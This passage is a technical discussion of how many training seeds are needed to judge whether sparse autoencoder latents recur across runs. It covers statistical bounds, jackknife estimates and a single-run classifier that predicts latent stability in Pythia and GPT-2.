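When a latent recurs in every new run, the number of runs limits what a team can conclude. If its reappearance probability is $p$, it will match in all $N$ other runs with probability $p^N$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p^N = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.05^{1/N}$$

The same reasoning gives an upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/N}$ for a latent that never matches.

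| Other runs | Lower bound if all match | Upper bound if none match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With three seeds, a team can check each latent against only two other runs. A latent that matches in both might still recur in only 22% of runs, and one that matches in neither might recur in 78%. To show that a latent meets the 0.95 standard, a team needs 60 SAEs, with the latent from one matching in all 59 others. The large Gemma SAE takes about a day to train, so the extra runs would occupy the same eight chips for about two months.

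Even the 96 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues leave some doubt about latents near the stability cutoff. For a latent with 91 matches out of 95, the fewest that count as stable, the 95% lower bound on the match rate is about 0.91. This uncertainty hardly affects their averages over thousands of latents, but it matters to anyone relying on one particular latent.

The bounds can be too cautious because they assume nothing else is known about the latent. By a rough calculation from the GPT-2 results, about three quarters of the latents that match in two other runs would be stable by the 96-seed standard. Two extra seeds are therefore a useful screen in similar settings, although the calculation relies on a distribution that took 96 runs to measure.

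The bounds are also valid only if the team chose the latent before looking at the matches. In a dictionary with thousands of latents, many with a 0.5 probability of matching in any given run will match in both of two other runs by chance. A team that searches for fully matched latents and reports the most interesting one should retest it with new seeds.

The same formula applies to a whole finding, such as the conclusion that a circuit relies on a certain kind of latent. If the finding holds in five retrained dictionaries out of five, the lower bound is 0.55, so it would probably hold in most runs. Two out of two isn't enough to support that conclusion. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that only 21% of features recurred across three seeds in SAEs trained on a small model of patient records, and it cautions against treating individual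 features as robust biomarkers. But its main findings, including those about predicting mortality, appeared stable in the runs examined, although it didn't measure how much they varied. Even perfect agreement among three seeds would have given a lower bound of only 0.22 for each finding.

### Why an average needs fewer runs

A team that wants to know only what share of a dictionary recurs needs far fewer runs, because one comparison gives a result for every latent. With 16,384 latents and an overlap of 75%, the standard error from counting alone would be

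$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{16{,}384}} \approx 0.003,$$

or about a third of a percentage point. This treats the latents as independent, which they aren't, since a bad run can affect thousands at once. A third seed helps to show whether the first pair was typical. This fits the experience of Song and colleagues that two or three runs give a stable average PW-MCC.

Even a precise average doesn't show which latents will recur, and Song and colleagues point out that it can hide a lot of instability among rare ones.

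Detecting smaller effects takes more seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues measured this with TopK SAEs of only 64 latents, trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model. They compared each pair of SAEs by the cost of redistributing activation from one dictionary to the other, which is higher when their latents fire on different tokens. They asked whether the SAEs differed more on stories about family than on those about animals. The average cost was about 1.05 for family and 1.03 for animals.

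To estimate how much this difference depends on the seeds, they used a jackknife, which leaves out one SAE at a time and recomputes the average. The intervals below are for the difference in cost:

| SAEs trained | Source of uncertainty | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Choice of documents | 0.0264 | 0.0228 to 0.0300 |
| 5 | Choice of seeds | 0.0264 | 0.0159 to 0.0369 |
| 20 | Both | 0.0261 | 0.0217 to 0.0305 |

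The interval for seeds is almost three times as wide as the one for documents. Testing the same five SAEs on more text would have made a team very certain about those five without showing how a new one would behave. The jackknife also accounts for the overlap between pairs. Twenty SAEs form 190 pairs, but the number of seeds limits the precision.

Five seeds were enough to establish the effect in this small model, but not to show that it holds in other models. When Suvorikova and colleagues trained a larger SAE with ten seeds on each of three larger models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the interval for the difference included zero in all three.

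### Predicting stability from one run

Lim and colleagues tested an approach that takes less compute, estimating from a single SAE which of its latents would recur. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the middle layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and 1 billion tokens. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then computed six statistics for each latent from one run, using 1.3 million tokens of new text, and left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times.

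One of the statistics, neighbour crowding, measures how close a latent's decoder vector is to others in the same dictionary. It is the average cosine similarity with the ten nearest:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $N_{10}(i)$ is the set of the ten latents nearest to latent $i$. The researchers rescaled each of the six statistics to mean zero and standard deviation one, then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the statistics into a probability that the latent is stable.

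They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With $k = 64$, all six statistics together reached 0.869, while firing frequency alone reached 0.610.

| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | Drop when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Closeness to the ten nearest decoder vectors | 0.816 | 0.032 |
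| Reconstruction contribution | Rise in error when the latent is set to zero | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | Average strength when it fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder row | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing frequency | Share of tokens on which it fires | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | Constant added before the activation function | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Reconstruction contribution predicts well by itself, but removing it makes almost no difference, so the other statistics must contain nearly the same information. Firing frequency predicts weakly by itself and adds nothing once the other five are known.

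Latents with close neighbours recurred across seeds more often than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected training with any seed to recover an isolated direction, and the directions learned in a crowded region to vary more between seeds.

Two checks count against the explanation that latents in crowded regions match more often because they have more chances to find some vector within the 0.7 threshold, even if it isn't the same feature. When the researchers rotated the other dictionary at random and labelled the closest matches as stable, crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC about 0.501). The activations of matched latents also agreed most in crowded regions, with a median correlation of 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of stable latents and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth.

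Lim and colleagues suggest instead that crowded regions correspond to important concepts, for which every run learns many latents, while isolated latents are more often accidents of initialization. This explanation fits the data but is untested. Their checks also concern latents that recur, so unstable latents could still be different directions within a shared subspace.

**Use on other models.** The method saves compute only if a team doesn't have to train several seeds to fit the classifier for each new model. Lim and colleagues therefore applied the classifier from Pythia-70M to SAEs for other models, after rescaling the six statistics to the new model's averages and spreads:

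| Language model | Classifier from Pythia-70M | Classifier fitted to this model | Firing frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| GPT-2 | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

The classifier works almost as well on larger Pythia models as one fitted to them, and somewhat less well on GPT-2. Without rescaling, the AUROC on GPT-2 fell to 0.414, worse than guessing, because reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much there as in Pythia-70M and dominated the score. Rescaling requires only the new SAE's own statistics, so it needs no extra seeds. Unlike this classifier, the one from Gerasimov and colleagues can't be applied to a model whose activations have a different number of dimensions, because it uses the decoder vectors themselves.

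The classifier transfers poorly between SAEs with different amounts of training. When Lim and colleagues fitted it after 50 million tokens and applied it after 1 billion, it scored at most 0.697. Only 15% of the labelled latents were stable at the earlier point, compared with 76% at the later one. The classifier also does worse when few latents are stable. At $k = 256$, the AUROC was 0.708 even for a classifier fitted to that setting.

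An AUROC of 0.869 is good enough to rank latents but not to determine reliably whether a particular latent is stable. Suppose the scores of stable and unstable latents follow bell curves of equal width, and a team chooses a cutoff that classifies 79% of each group correctly. With 76% of latents stable, about 92% of those classified as stable would be stable, but only about 54% of those classified as unstable would be unstable. Discarding every latent that scores below the cutoff would therefore remove many that recur across seeds.

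Real use would also be harder than this test. Lim and colleagues excluded latents that matched in only one of the two other runs. On Pythia-160M, this removed roughly 16% of the latents that fired often enough to be considered, and a team with only one run could not identify them. Latents were labelled stable based on two matches, although labels from five seeds gave slightly better predictions. Every run used the same data in the same order, and the method is untested on other architectures and layers.

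A team can use a single-run score to decide which latents to test with new seeds. The score only ranks latents already in the dictionary, so it can't help check a claim that a feature is absent.
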